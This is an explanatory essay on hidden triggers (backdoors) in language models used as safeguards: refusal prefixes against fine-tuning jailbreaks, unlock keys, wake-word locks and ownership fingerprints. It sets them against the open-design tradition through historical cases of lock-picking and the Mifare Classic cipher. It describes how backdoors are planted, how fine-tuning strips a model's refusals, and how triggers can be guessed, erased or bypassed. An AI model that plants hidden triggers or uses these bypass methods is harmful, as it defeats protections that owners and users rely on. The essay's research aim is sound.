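# Safety mechanisms that work only while attackers do not know the trigger

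## Hidden protective triggers and the meaning of security by obscurity

A hidden trigger is a secret input pattern that someone has trained an AI model to answer with a behaviour it does not otherwise show. Some researchers propose hidden triggers as safeguards. Examples include a phrase that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, a password that unlocks medical knowledge, and a meaningless string that draws an odd answer identifying the model's owner. These triggers work wholly or partly because attackers do not know them. Cryptographers use the term "security by obscurity" for relying mainly on attackers' ignorance of how a system works, and they have distrusted it since the nineteenth century. Much of the disagreement about hidden triggers is over whether that distrust applies to them.

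### How a trigger gets into a model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the example text. Most of the training happens once, on trillions of words. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on fewer examples, which shifts the weights slightly and gives the model new behaviours. A system prompt is text that the company running the model places before the user's text, usually out of the user's sight. The model processes the two together, and its weights stay the same. Installing a hidden trigger takes training, but once it is installed, text from the user or in the system prompt is enough to set it off.

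*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless example of a hidden trigger. The team built a family of English-French models and planted 25,600 passages in the training data that began in English and switched to French after the same three Latin words. Another 25,600 passages switched to German after a different Latin sequence. Each passage appeared only once in training, among trillions of other words. When the team added the French trigger to 1,000 English documents from outside the training data, the smallest model switched to French 91.2% of the time, the middle-sized model, with 8 billion weights, 98.9%, and the largest 99.3%.

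Two later studies examined how these models process the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model. Components in the early layers combine the pieces of the three words into a single signal at the last position of the input, the middle layers carry that signal along, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) ranked the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Five of the ten most important heads for the French trigger are also among the ten most important for ordinary French, so the trigger is not isolated in its own part of the model.

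### The general form

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, write the mechanism as a formula that fits all of these cases:

output(x) = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise.

Here x is the whole input, including the system prompt, and f(x) is the model's ordinary response. T is the trigger, and A is the activation test, which equals 1 when the model detects T in x. U(x) is the special behaviour, which the paper calls the utility. In the Latin example, T is the three words and U(x) is a continuation in French.

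To teach the model the formula, the developer trains it on two sets of examples. The first pairs ordinary requests with ordinary answers, and the second pairs requests accompanied by T with answers that follow U. Training lowers the model's combined error on both sets, with a weight λ that sets how much the triggered set counts. Li and colleagues used 200 examples of each kind, but 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough on two of their four models.

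The formula makes A look simpler than it is in a trained model. In a conventional program, A would be an exact comparison of strings that a programmer could read. In a trained model, A is whatever detector the training produced, and it may accept inputs that its designer never intended. Kulumba and colleagues tried the three Latin words in all six possible orders. Five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, the complete reversal, worked about 70% of the time. When they scrambled the fragments inside the words, only 12% of the inputs shifted the model towards French. The model had therefore learned something close to "these three words, in nearly any order", although the training passages had shown only one order.

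A learned detector can also miss a trigger that is present or fire when there is none. Across four models and four tasks, Li and colleagues report an average activation rate of 97% with the trigger and under 2% without it. The weakest combination, an access-control trigger on Google's Gemma-2-9B, had an activation rate of 82%. These rates are good for a learned behavior but rather poor for a security control, though how serious an error is depends on what the trigger is for.

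Most research on this mechanism treats it as an attack and calls it a backdoor. Typically, an adversary tampers with training data so that a model behaves normally until the adversary's phrase appears. The idea goes back to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. When researchers began using the technique for protection, some called the results "positive backdoors". Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, want the field to drop that label because it suggests that good intentions make the mechanism safe, and they propose "secret alignment" as a neutral name. Their point holds under either name because the formula has no term for intent. In the plain sense, a backdoor is any hidden trigger together with its behaviour, whoever installed it and for whatever purpose.

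### Four uses, and what an attacker wants from each

A safety trigger is a secret phrase that the provider places in the system prompt. While the phrase is present, it protects the model by producing the special behaviour U, which here is refusing harmful requests. The attacker wants to remove the trigger or override it with a stronger influence on the model. Learning the phrase does not by itself help much, because the provider controls whether it is in the prompt, but it may help the attacker work out a countermeasure.

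With an unlocking trigger, the model withholds something by default, and U(x) is the full answer. In SudoLM, one of the proposals that Li and Kim examine, a model declines medical questions unless the prompt contains a secret string called the SudoKey. The attacker wants to obtain that string or get the withheld answer without it. Anyone who learns the string has the same access as a legitimate user for as long as the string stays valid.

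Owners use a fingerprint to show where a model came from. They train the model to answer a secret prompt with a fixed phrase, and if a competitor's product later gives the same phrase to the same prompt, that is evidence of copying. A fingerprint does not prevent access to the model. It becomes useful after an attacker already has a copy, and the attacker wants to find and erase it before the owner tests for it.

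In a trap, the attacker unknowingly supplies the trigger. The owner picks a pattern that attackers have reason to produce and honest users have little reason to, and attaches a response to it, such as a refusal or a telltale phrase that the owner's monitoring will catch. Attackers want to avoid the pattern, but that is hard if they don't suspect it exists.

The same formula therefore describes safeguards that fail in different ways. If later training erases the association between trigger and behavior, a safety trigger no longer protects anyone and a fingerprint no longer identifies the model. An unlocking trigger might fail by refusing authorized users or by answering everyone. Some benign triggers fall outside this scheme. Li and colleagues include one that only changes a model's tone, which nobody has much reason to attack.

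### What the attacker can reach

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. For hidden triggers, capability mostly means access to the model, which has three levels.

An attacker with query access can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of a chatbot. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also upload training examples, have the provider train the model on them, and use the result. This changes the weights, but the customer never sees them, and the provider still runs the model and writes the system prompt. An attacker with full weights has the model itself, either because its developer released it as an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and alter, or because somebody stole it. This attacker can do everything the customers can, and can also inspect the weights,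 edit them and try unlimited inputs on private machines, with no provider adding a system prompt.

Published proposals tend to consider only one level of attacker access. Li and Kim set out the assumptions behind three of them. In SudoLM, the attacker can only send queries and does not have the key. In a safety trigger that they call SafeTrigger, the provider runs a fine-tuning service and can put text in front of every request without the user seeing it. In Instructional Fingerprinting, the attacker has downloaded the weights, retrains them in any way, and then offers the result as a new model. A claim that a trigger works is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of access. SafeTrigger, for example, depends on the provider's control of the prompt, which is lost if the weights leak, even if the attacker never learns the trigger phrase.

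### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

The rule against security by obscurity comes from military telegraphy. In *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The one that became famous is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

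Kerckhoffs says outright that by secrecy he means that of the material part of the system, the tables, codebooks and machines that people need in order to use it, and not that of the key. The French army of his day relied on a codebook, which had to be in many hands to be of any use and could be captured whenever one of its holders went into battle. A key is small, and another of his six requirements is that correspondents can remember it without written notes and change it whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think this demand for replaceable keys is the part that people now tend to forget. Kerckhoffs thought it essential but warned against relying on it, since an army in a long campaign may be unable to change keys in practice.

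*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives a stricter modern wording, in which security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should consider everything else public knowledge. It adds that each secret in any security system is a place where the system can break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. Engineers call a system built this way an open design. The rule still allows a design to be kept secret, as long as protection does not depend on that secrecy. An army may, for example, keep its cipher machine in a locked room if losing the machine would do no harm.

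In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon restates the idea by assuming that "the enemy knows the system being used". His first reason is that this makes the mathematics tractable. He then answers the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. If the enemy is unsure which of several ciphers is in use, one can count the choice of cipher as part of the key. The assumption is also safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. On this account, a message stays secret because the sender might have chosen other keys, so a system with only one possible key provides no secrecy.

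People who quote the maxim rarely mention that Shannon limits the scope of his theory. He sets aside what he calls concealment systems, such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of a message. He regards those as mainly a psychological problem and treats only ciphers whose existence is no secret. A hidden trigger is partly a cipher and partly a concealment system. The particular words that activate it resemble a key, but it usually also relies on nobody suspecting that there are special words to look for. The maxim alone therefore does not settle whether such a mechanism is acceptable.

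### Four things that may be secret

"The trigger is secret" can mean at least four things. The owner may hide that a mechanism exists. The owner may admit that it exists but hide how it works, including how the training was done, where in the input the trigger sits, and what the response looks like. The owner may explain all of that and hide only the trigger's value. Or the owner may hide the inputs and attacks already known to defeat the mechanism.

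In practice, some of these secrets can be disclosed while others are kept. The Latin-trigger models' developers announced that the triggers existed, described the method down to the number of training passages, and released the weights. The follow-up studies withhold only the trigger words. Lasnier and colleagues print a placeholder for them, and Kulumba and colleagues call them A, B and C. The latter paper also reports that the order of the words hardly matters, a failure that makes the trigger easier to guess. A secret can also be kept from some people and not from others. Li and colleagues describe their triggers as auditable and also as invisible to end users. Both can be true if an auditor knows that the mechanism exists and users do not know the words.

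In the terms of Kerckhoffs's 1883 article, the trigger's value corresponds to the key, and the mechanism's design corresponds to the codebooks and machines. Hiding the mechanism's existence is the concealment that Shannon left out of his analysis. Kerckhoffs also discussed known failures in his article, explaining how to break ciphers then in use and insisting that this did not make him a bad citizen.

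The secrets also differ in how well an owner can recover from a leak. An owner can replace a leaked trigger value by retraining, but copies that other people already have will keep the old value. Once attackers know that a mechanism exists, the owner can't make that secret again. Attackers may also discover a failure the owner already knows about without any leak, by finding it themselves.

People disagree about which of the four secrets protection may depend on. Those who propose hidden triggers as safeguards would rely on the trigger's value staying secret, and often on attackers not suspecting that a trigger exists. Defenders of open design would rely only on the value, and only if, like a real key, it is hard to guess, hard to extract and easy to replace. Those who accept obscurity as one layer would keep any of the four secret, provided that other protections still work when the secret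 gets out.

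## The case for hidden triggers as safeguards

Proponents of hidden triggers usually start from a practical problem that other methods solve poorly or inefficiently. The best-developed proposal concerns fine-tuning services, where a customer can train away a model's refusals by uploading a few harmful questions with helpful answers. The provider then hosts a model that will, for example, give advice on running a scam. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that removed an OpenAI model's refusals with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

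The provider could remedy this by adding safety examples, meaning harmful questions answered with refusals, to the customer's data, but the same earlier work found that this takes a lot of them. Attackers can plant a backdoor by tampering with only around 1% of a large training set. Wang and colleagues used the same technique but made refusal the triggered behaviour. Their method, Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment, is what Li and Kim describe as SafeTrigger.

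### Installing refusals during a customer's training

In the main experiment, the customer uploaded 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, each with a system prompt telling the model always to execute users' instructions. The provider added 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm in the researchers' test set, such as malware, fraud and privacy violation. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, generated the refusals in these examples.

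The provider puts a secret prefix in front of the system prompt in those 11 examples and leaves the customer's 100 as they are. The prefix is 150 random tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments in which a model reads text), and it looks like a long line of gibberish in several alphabets. The provider then fine-tunes the model on all 111 examples at once, lowering this sum:

loss = Σ over customer's examples of −log p(a | s, u) + Σ over safety examples of −log p(a | k + s, u)

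Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, a is the answer in the training example and k is the secret prefix. p is the probability the model assigns to that answer, so the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the answers in the data. Li and colleagues give the general form of this two-part training, and the version here puts no extra weight on the triggered examples.

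Without the prefix, the two sums would conflict, because the model would be trained to comply 100 times and refuse 11 times on the same sort of question under the same system prompt. With the prefix, the model can fit both sets of examples by learning to comply when the prefix is absent and refuse when it is present. Wang and colleagues think the attacker's own examples may even help, since they show the model how to respond without the prefix.

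Once the fine-tuned model is running, the provider adds the prefix to every request. The provider does not need to identify dangerous requests, because the model still answers harmless questions normally with the prefix in place.

### How well the refusals held

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 275 harmful questions kept out of the safety examples. They report the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack obtains the behaviour the safeguard should prevent. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

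| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| After the attack, no defence | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| After the attack, 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| After the attack, 11 safety examples with the trigger | 3.64% | 14.91% |
| The same triggered model, run without the prefix | 26.18% | not reported |

For Llama-2, 3.64% is 10 of 275 questions, one more than the model answered before the attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered less fully, answering 41 questions compared with 15 before the attack, although ordinary safety examples helped it very little.

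In the last row, leaving out the prefix lets 72 harmful questions through instead of 10. When Wang and colleagues added the prefix to a model trained on ordinary safety examples, the rate fell only from 34.91% to 33.09%, as expected. A gibberish prefix therefore has almost no effect unless the model has learned what it means.

The scoring is rather crude because the list of refusal phrases includes the bare word "illegal", so a harmful answer that mentions the law in passing would count as a refusal. But Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and found the same pattern. Llama-2 scored 4.68 with no defence, 2.49 with ordinary safety examples and 1.22 with the trigger. The trigger did not noticeably damage general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a science test fell from 82% to 69%, but it fell about as far with no defence, so the harmful training caused the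 drop.

Few real customers would upload only harmful examples. In a second set of experiments on Llama-2, Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 ordinary ones for summarising dialogues. The attack success rate was 72.00% with no defence, 22.55% with ordinary safety examples and 10.55% with the trigger. When the ordinary examples were for writing database queries, the rates were 55.64%, 14.55% and 6.91%. The models performed only slightly worse at the customer's task.

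The method also helped customers who meant no harm. Training on the ordinary examples alone raised the share of harmful questions the model answered from 3.27% to 6.55% for the first task and 8.73% for the second. Adding 55 triggered safety examples lowered the share to 0.73% for both. This may be the most attractive use of the method, since these customers aren't trying to defeat it.

These results date from 2024, and both models are now several generations old. The choice of examples also mattered a good deal. The rate on Llama-2 was 20.73% when a model wrote the 11 questions, instead of one being picked from each category, so using 11 examples is not a general recipe.

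### Why the prefix is gibberish

Wang and colleagues made the prefix out of random tokens mainly to stop customers from guessing it. A sentence like "You are a helpful assistant" would be easy to guess. A customer who knew the prefix could, for example, put it in front of the harmful examples in the upload, and training would then teach the model to comply after the prefix too.

They also suspect that models learn gibberish more readily as a trigger because it looks like nothing else in the data. Their comparison gives this some support. The attack success rate was 3.64% with the random prefix, 7.27% with a readable safety prompt of about the same length written by GPT-4, and 7.64% with Llama 2's standard system prompt. Longer random prefixes worked better, until the gain levelled off at about 150 tokens.

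Ten questions got through with a random prefix, compared with 20 or 21 with readable text and 96 with ordinary safety examples. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a distinctive prefix at all. Llama 2's standard prompt is public, but it still worked because the simulated attacker never tried to exploit it. These experiments show that a trigger can preserve refusals during hostile training, but they do not measure how much secrecy contributes, since no attacker in them knew or looked for the prefix.

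### Keys that users hold

A provider can keep a safety trigger on its own servers, but it has to give an unlocking trigger to the people meant to use it. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a doctor who asks a chatbot about prescription drugs and gets the same refusal as everyone else. A company could build separate models for professionals and the public, but it would have to train and maintain both. It could instead filter a single model's answers, but Liu and colleagues expect the filter to refuse too much, because a model that does not know who is asking will mix restricted and public knowledge in the same answer.

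They propose a single model locked with the SudoKey, which consists of ten random tokens and goes in the system prompt. They train it with preference optimisation, in which each question comes with a better and a worse answer. For a medical question with the key, the full answer is the better one and a refusal the worse. Without the key, the two swap places. For questions on other subjects, a helpful answer always beats a refusal. For each pair, training lowers

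loss = −log σ(β[log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse))])

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability that it gave before this training began, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model drifts from its starting point. The key needs no special term. It is simply part of the prompt from which the model computes the probabilities.

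Liu and colleagues used about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online medical forum, keeping a fifth for testing. Across three Llama models, the decision to answer or refuse was right at least 99.7% of the time. Answers given with the key were about as good as those of a model fine-tuned on the same medical data without a lock.

A second experiment guarded particular facts instead of a whole subject. The models learned the life stories of 200 invented authors, and the key then guarded 20 of them. Accuracy was between 94.75% and 98.13%, but a model that refused every guarded question, with or without the key, would score 90.91%, because most of the test questions were about unguarded authors. The precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report imply that the three models answered roughly 17%, 1% and 11% of the guarded questions that came without the key. Rates of 17%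 and 11% would be far too high for sensitive personal data.

Liu and colleagues also tried to guess the key with ten random strings at each of three lengths, and the models refused every guarded question. (This is hard to reconcile with the leaks just described, which happened with no key at all.) They conclude that only the exact key works. Blind guessing is certainly hopeless, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 different ten-token keys. But thirty random strings per model are little evidence about near misses or cleverer searches.

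The weaknesses Liu and colleagues acknowledge concern how the key is managed. Every authorised user has the same key, any of them could leak it, and it is fixed in the model during training. Kerckhoffs objected to codebooks for much the same reasons.

*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers a smaller group of users, the staff of a single organisation. The organisation has fine-tuned a model on private data through a provider's service, and its staff reach the model with an API key, a password-like string that identifies the account. A disgruntled employee or an intruder who gets hold of the key can question the model about the organisation's business. *Identity Lock* adds a second secret, a phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", without which the model does not answer.

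The organisation can install this lock without help from the provider. It puts the wake words in front of 90% of the questions in its own training data and keeps the correct answers. For the other 10%, it leaves the questions unchanged and replaces the answers with "Sorry, I don't know." The attacker in this design knows that the prompt controls some kind of lock, but not the details, such as the words themselves. This lock is therefore closer to open design than a scheme that depends on nobody suspecting a trigger.

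Six open-weight models answered nearly every question when given the wake words. Without them, the models answered fewer than 5% of questions on most test sets and 14% on the worst. Su and colleagues also locked GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without the wake words, it answered 1% of multiple-choice questions but 19.45% of medical questions in dialogue form, so someone with a stolen API key would still have got some medical answers.

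Su and colleagues also tested guesses close in meaning to the wake word, which the SudoLM test did not. When the wake word was "Vivid", the synonyms "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" unlocked practically everything, and the unrelated word "Spark" unlocked a third. "SylphicMind" held up much better, although "EtherealMind" unlocked it 99.81% of the time. Su and colleagues therefore recommend invented words, and add that the owner could easily notice a long run of failed guesses. Their results suggest that a trained lock responds to something like the meaning of a readable phrase, which is a good argument for using random tokens if people can tolerate them.

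### Proof of origin

Fingerprints are typically meant for a developer who releases weights under a licence that forbids commercial use and later suspects that a rival's product is built on them. Comparing the two models' weights does not settle the question. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how far 14 models were from Meta's LLaMA2 7B, and one model derived from it was further away than any of the three unrelated models. The developer also cannot compare weights if the rival sells only query access.

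In Xu and colleagues' method, the publisher chooses ten private keys. Each key is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The model learns to answer all ten with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set has at most 60 examples, of which 50 are ordinary instructions that keep the model from producing nonsense. This training took about a minute on one graphics processor for a model with 13 billion weights.

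The difficulty is making the fingerprint survive when the copier trains the model further. Xu and colleagues fingerprinted 11 models and trained copies of them on public datasets, as a copier might, producing 51 altered models. When they implanted the fingerprints by simply fine-tuning all the weights, 32% to 44% of the fingerprints survived in ten of the models and 78% in the eleventh. With a more elaborate method, all of them survived in every model.

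In that version, the publisher trains a small extra module, called an adapter, and keeps it private. To check a suspect model, the publisher takes only that model's embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and runs them with the adapter and its own copy of the remaining weights. The test therefore excludes most of the copier's changes. But the publisher needs the suspect model's weights, and a company that sells only query access is unlikely to provide them.

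For that situation, Xu and colleagues rewrote the fingerprint as a short dialogue and trained the model to produce only the answer, not the random key. Every fingerprint then survived in 11 of 12 combinations of model and later training, and 75% survived in the twelfth. The dialogue version is less selective, though. In most combinations, similar but wrong keys drew the hedgehog answer less than 1% of the time, but in one they drew it 35.7% of the time. The later training was also ordinary, not a deliberate attempt to erase the fingerprints.

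A fingerprint has to convince other people that a model belongs to its publisher, which is harder if the publisher has kept the fingerprint completely secret. A dishonest publisher could train a new adapter that makes a rival's model say "hedgehog" and then claim the model as its own. Xu and colleagues suggest that publishers register their keys and adapters with a trusted third party at release. They admit that setting up this third party raises legal and practical problems, and that it could leak the secrets it holds.

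### Putting several triggers in one model

These proposals are hard to compare because they used different models, data and measures. *Backdoor4Good* (Li et al., March 2026) runs the same tests on safety, access-control, identity and style triggers. It uses four small, older models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 13B. The high activation rates given earlier come from these models immediately after the triggers were installed.

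Li and colleagues then trained the models further to see whether the triggers lasted. The triggers mostly kept working after training on general instruction data. Training on computer code weakened some of them, and in certain models the safety trigger was more sensitive than the others. When a trigger weakened, the model tended to act as though the trigger were absent rather than produce the special behaviour at random. Li and colleagues regard this failure as fairly benign. That is true for an identity label, but in one of their examples the safety model goes along with a request for an app to evade speed cameras when the trigger is missing.

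The customer's training is less likely to remove the trigger in Wang and colleagues' method, because the provider installs it during that training and can do so again each time. Li and colleagues install their trigger beforehand, so it has to survive the training. A provider that controls every round of training can use the safer approach of installing the trigger during training, but a developer who has released the weights cannot.

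Triggers can also interfere with each other. Llama 3.1 and Qwen still responded almost perfectly to each of the four triggers when all were in one model. On Gemma, the access-control trigger became much less reliable than it had been alone, and Li and colleagues think that stronger behaviours such as refusal can suppress weaker ones. Xu and colleagues, however, put three fingerprints into one Llama 2 model, one after another, and all three survived. Those triggers all called for the same harmless answer, so there was little conflict between them.

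The evidence that triggers leave general ability intact is mixed in quality. Li and colleagues used five tests, but on one of them, a two-way choice about whether one sentence follows from another, all 16 combinations of model and task scored exactly 0.50. Guessing would give the same score, so the test could hardly have detected any damage.

Li and colleagues are not quite consistent about secrecy. They write that beneficial triggers, unlike malicious ones, are typically "transparent and semantically meaningful", and several of theirs are plain labels containing words such as "safety mode". Yet they hide all of them from end users, and for proving ownership they want a trigger that is secret and hard to guess. These positions are compatible if the protection comes mainly from controlling the system prompt, because a readable label is good enough when only the owner can put it there. Li and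 colleagues do recommend the method for deployments where the owner keeps control of the system prompt.

### Cost, convenience and actual use

The proponents' most persuasive argument is probably that triggers take little effort to add. Wang and colleagues needed 11 extra examples, and Xu and colleagues about a minute of training. Li and colleagues installed each of theirs in two to four minutes on a single graphics processor. The methods use system prompts and fine-tuning services, which already exist, so nobody has to redesign the model or build new infrastructure. One model can serve both doctors and the public, and a customer can add a lock that the provider does not offer. Ordinary users don't have to do anything about safety triggers and fingerprints, or even know they exist. If a safeguard takes this little effort, it can be worth having even when it sometimes fails.

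The case for hidden triggers is weaker when the alternative is ordinary software. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Su and colleagues compare their locks with a program that checks a password before passing the request to the model. Such a program would reject synonyms of the password, and the owner could change the password without retraining the model. A password check alone cannot separate restricted from public knowledge inside one model, which partly justifies the lock from Liu and colleagues, but the lock from Su and colleagues covers everything the model does and so lacks this justification. The best argument for Su and colleagues' lock is that a customer of a fine-tuning service may be unable to change the provider's login system but can always change its own training data. The safety method also requires more computation, because the model has to process 150 extra tokens with every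 request.

None of the five papers names a provider that relies on the paper's mechanism in a deployed product. Wang and colleagues and Su and colleagues worked with commercial models, but as customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Wang's team played the provider's part. The announced triggers in the public *Gaperon* models only switch languages, so they are not safeguards. No provider appears to have said publicly that its model's refusals or access controls depend on a hidden trigger. This is weak evidence that none do, because a provider that relied on attackers not suspecting a trigger would have good reason not to disclose it.

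## The case for open design

A provider that keeps such a trigger secret withholds what defenders of open design most want published. They hold that a protection should keep working even when attackers know everything about it except a replaceable key. Most also predict that if a design is public, outsiders will find its flaws and the owner will fix them sooner. Kerckhoffs set out only the design requirement. The prediction has a separate history that goes back to locks, and it is harder to apply to AI than the requirement is.

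### Hobbs and the unpickable locks

In 1851, two English locks had a reputation for being unpickable: Bramah's, patented in 1785, and Chubb's "detector" lock, patented in 1818. Alfred Charles Hobbs, who was representing an American lock-maker at London's Great Exhibition, picked both. Hobbs and Dodd (1853) reprint the evidence in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*. On 22 July, eleven witnesses watched Hobbs open a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in 25 minutes and lock it again in seven, without damage. The Bramah lock had stood for years in the maker's shop window, beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs picked it in 51 hours, spread over sixteen days.

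The Chubb lock had six metal tumblers. The right key lifted each one to a set height so that a stud on the bolt could pass. Hobbs kept steady pressure on the bolt with a lever and a hanging weight, which pressed the stud against whichever tumbler stuck out furthest and made that tumbler feel stiff. He raised it until it came free, felt for the next stiff one, and carried on until the bolt slid back. If each tumbler had ten possible heights, there would be a million possible keys, but someone who can solve the tumblers one at a time needs at most 60 trials. A large number of possible keys is therefore not enough to protect a lock or a trigger if an attacker can work out the key piece by piece.

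Neither design was secret, since both makers held patents. Buyers did not know that the locks could fail, although some of the evidence was already in print. About fifteen years earlier, an encyclopaedia had warned that Chubb's detector, a part meant to reveal tampering, might help a picker judge how high to lift the tumblers. At a meeting before the Exhibition, a Mr Farey described how one might feel for the parts of a Bramah lock one by one, then dismissed the idea because he thought Bramah's workmanship was too good. According to *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), Bramah's challenge had drawn only one contestant before Hobbs. Making a design public evidently does little good until someone competent has a reason to attack it.

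Hobbs and Dodd reject the worry that discussing the weaknesses of locks would teach burglars their trade. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," they write, and already know more about it than honest people could teach them. In their view, it is mostly the owners who are ignorant and go on trusting bad locks. They compare this to the exposure of how dealers adulterated London's milk, which taught customers a good deal about a practice the milkmen already knew. The Spectator's *Society of Arts* reports that at a lecture by Hobbs in January 1852, the chairman asked the audience whether Hobbs should explain how to pick the Bramah lock, and an overwhelming majority said yes.

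Publicity led to at least one repair. Chubb added teeth and notches that jammed the tumblers under steady pressure, although according to the treatise a skilled picker could still get round them. The treatise is hardly neutral, as Hobbs corrected its proofs and worked for a competitor of both firms. Churchill regards the lock-picking contests of the period largely as marketing and finds that they improved products less than many had hoped. Changes to new locks also did nothing for the locks already on people's doors.

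### From a military rule to a general one

Computer scientists made the idea a general rule in the 1970s. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer drew up five design principles in 1974 from experience with Multics, an early computer system that many users shared. Saltzer and Schroeder expanded that work into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of open design applies Kerckhoffs's rule to computer systems, where the secrets to protect include passwords as well as keys.

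In "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", Saltzer and Schroeder give practical reasons for open design. Many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough before relying on it. They also think it unrealistic to expect a widely distributed system to stay secret, which applies especially to open-weight models.

Like Petitcolas, Schneier (2002) argues in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* that extra secrets make a system fragile. He also asks how far this rule extends beyond cryptography. Cryptographers can compress everything that must stay hidden into one short key, but airline security can't. It has dozens of secrets, from the design of the cockpit door to the settings of the bomb detectors, and different groups of people know each one. By this measure, a trigger is fairly good if only its value is secret,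 but rather bad if its owner also relies on nobody looking for it.

Schneier treats whether a design needs secrecy and whether to publish it as separate questions. Publication helps in cryptography because many capable people are willing to examine new ciphers, and because others on the same side are building ciphers and can learn from the mistakes. Where either condition is missing, publication may not help. Schneier's example of a design to keep classified is missile guidance, since enemies could use it and few friends could. Hidden triggers seem to meet both conditions, at least in part, because many researchers study backdoors and several groups are proposing protective ones.

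Schneier could not name a single cipher developed in secret that proved free of flaws when outsiders saw it. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, draw the same lesson from the history of codebreaking, in which open analysis repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the designers had missed. Schneier (2003) also argues, in *Internet Shield*, that secrecy usually contributes to a false feeling of security.

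### The secret cipher in the Mifare Classic card

The Mifare Classic is a contactless card that the Austrian company Mikron launched in 1994. Philips later bought Mikron, and NXP, Philips's former chip division, went on selling the card. Transport systems in London and the Netherlands used it for tickets, and many employers used it for door passes. The card and the reader use a cipher called Crypto-1 to prove to each other that they hold the same 48-bit key. The manufacturer kept the design of Crypto-1 secret as well as the keys.

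That secrecy lasted about thirteen years. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hackers' congress in Berlin that they had recovered much of the design. They and their colleagues had dissolved cards in acetone to expose the chips, polished them down layer by layer, and photographed each layer through a microscope. Software then identified the logic gates. They also found that the card's random numbers, which are supposed to make every exchange different, came from a generator with only about 65,000 possible states. The generator restarted from the same state whenever a reader powered up the card, so an attacker with good timing could make the card repeat a number.

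A group at Radboud University reconstructed the cipher and the rest of the protocol in 2008. Their attack recovered the key from one or two exchanges with a genuine reader, in less than a second on an ordinary computer. With the key, an attacker could copy a pass or restore a spent travel card to its earlier balance. NXP sued to prevent publication and lost, and *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* appeared that October. By 2009 the cryptographer Nicolas Courtois had an attack that required a few minutes close to the victim's card and no genuine reader.

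NXP released a successor that could use AES, a public cipher, and London later issued its Oyster travel cards with a different chip. Operators had to replace the old cards because their cipher was built into the hardware and could not be repaired.

Crypto-1 would have been weak even as a public cipher, because its 48-bit key is short. But secrecy delayed outside review until hundreds of millions of cards were in use. A competent reviewer would probably have caught the flaw in the random number generator, in particular, in 1994. Someone who favours obscurity could fairly reply that thirteen years is a respectable life for a cheap ticket, though this assumes that no criminal had secretly taken a chip apart before 2007, which nobody can know.

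### A game between good and bad hackers

Cases like these may be unrepresentative, and it is hard to know what would have happened to a secret system if its owner had published it. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, therefore use a theoretical model of the choice facing people who look for flaws. They test one common argument against obscurity, that it lets attackers learn of a problem long before most defenders do.

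In their model, good hackers report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, and bad hackers exploit it or sell it. Each hacker picks one system to examine, without knowing what the others will pick. Open systems cost nothing to examine. Closed ones cost an amount k, which covers things like the work of reverse engineering and the risk of a lawsuit. The first to find a flaw "wins" the system. If n hackers examine the same system, hacker i wins with probability

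p(i) = w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)]

where s is a hacker's skill and w is a weight that rises with skill. Bad hackers gain more from winning, because stolen data and ransom pay better than professional reputation or the rewards that companies offer for bug reports.

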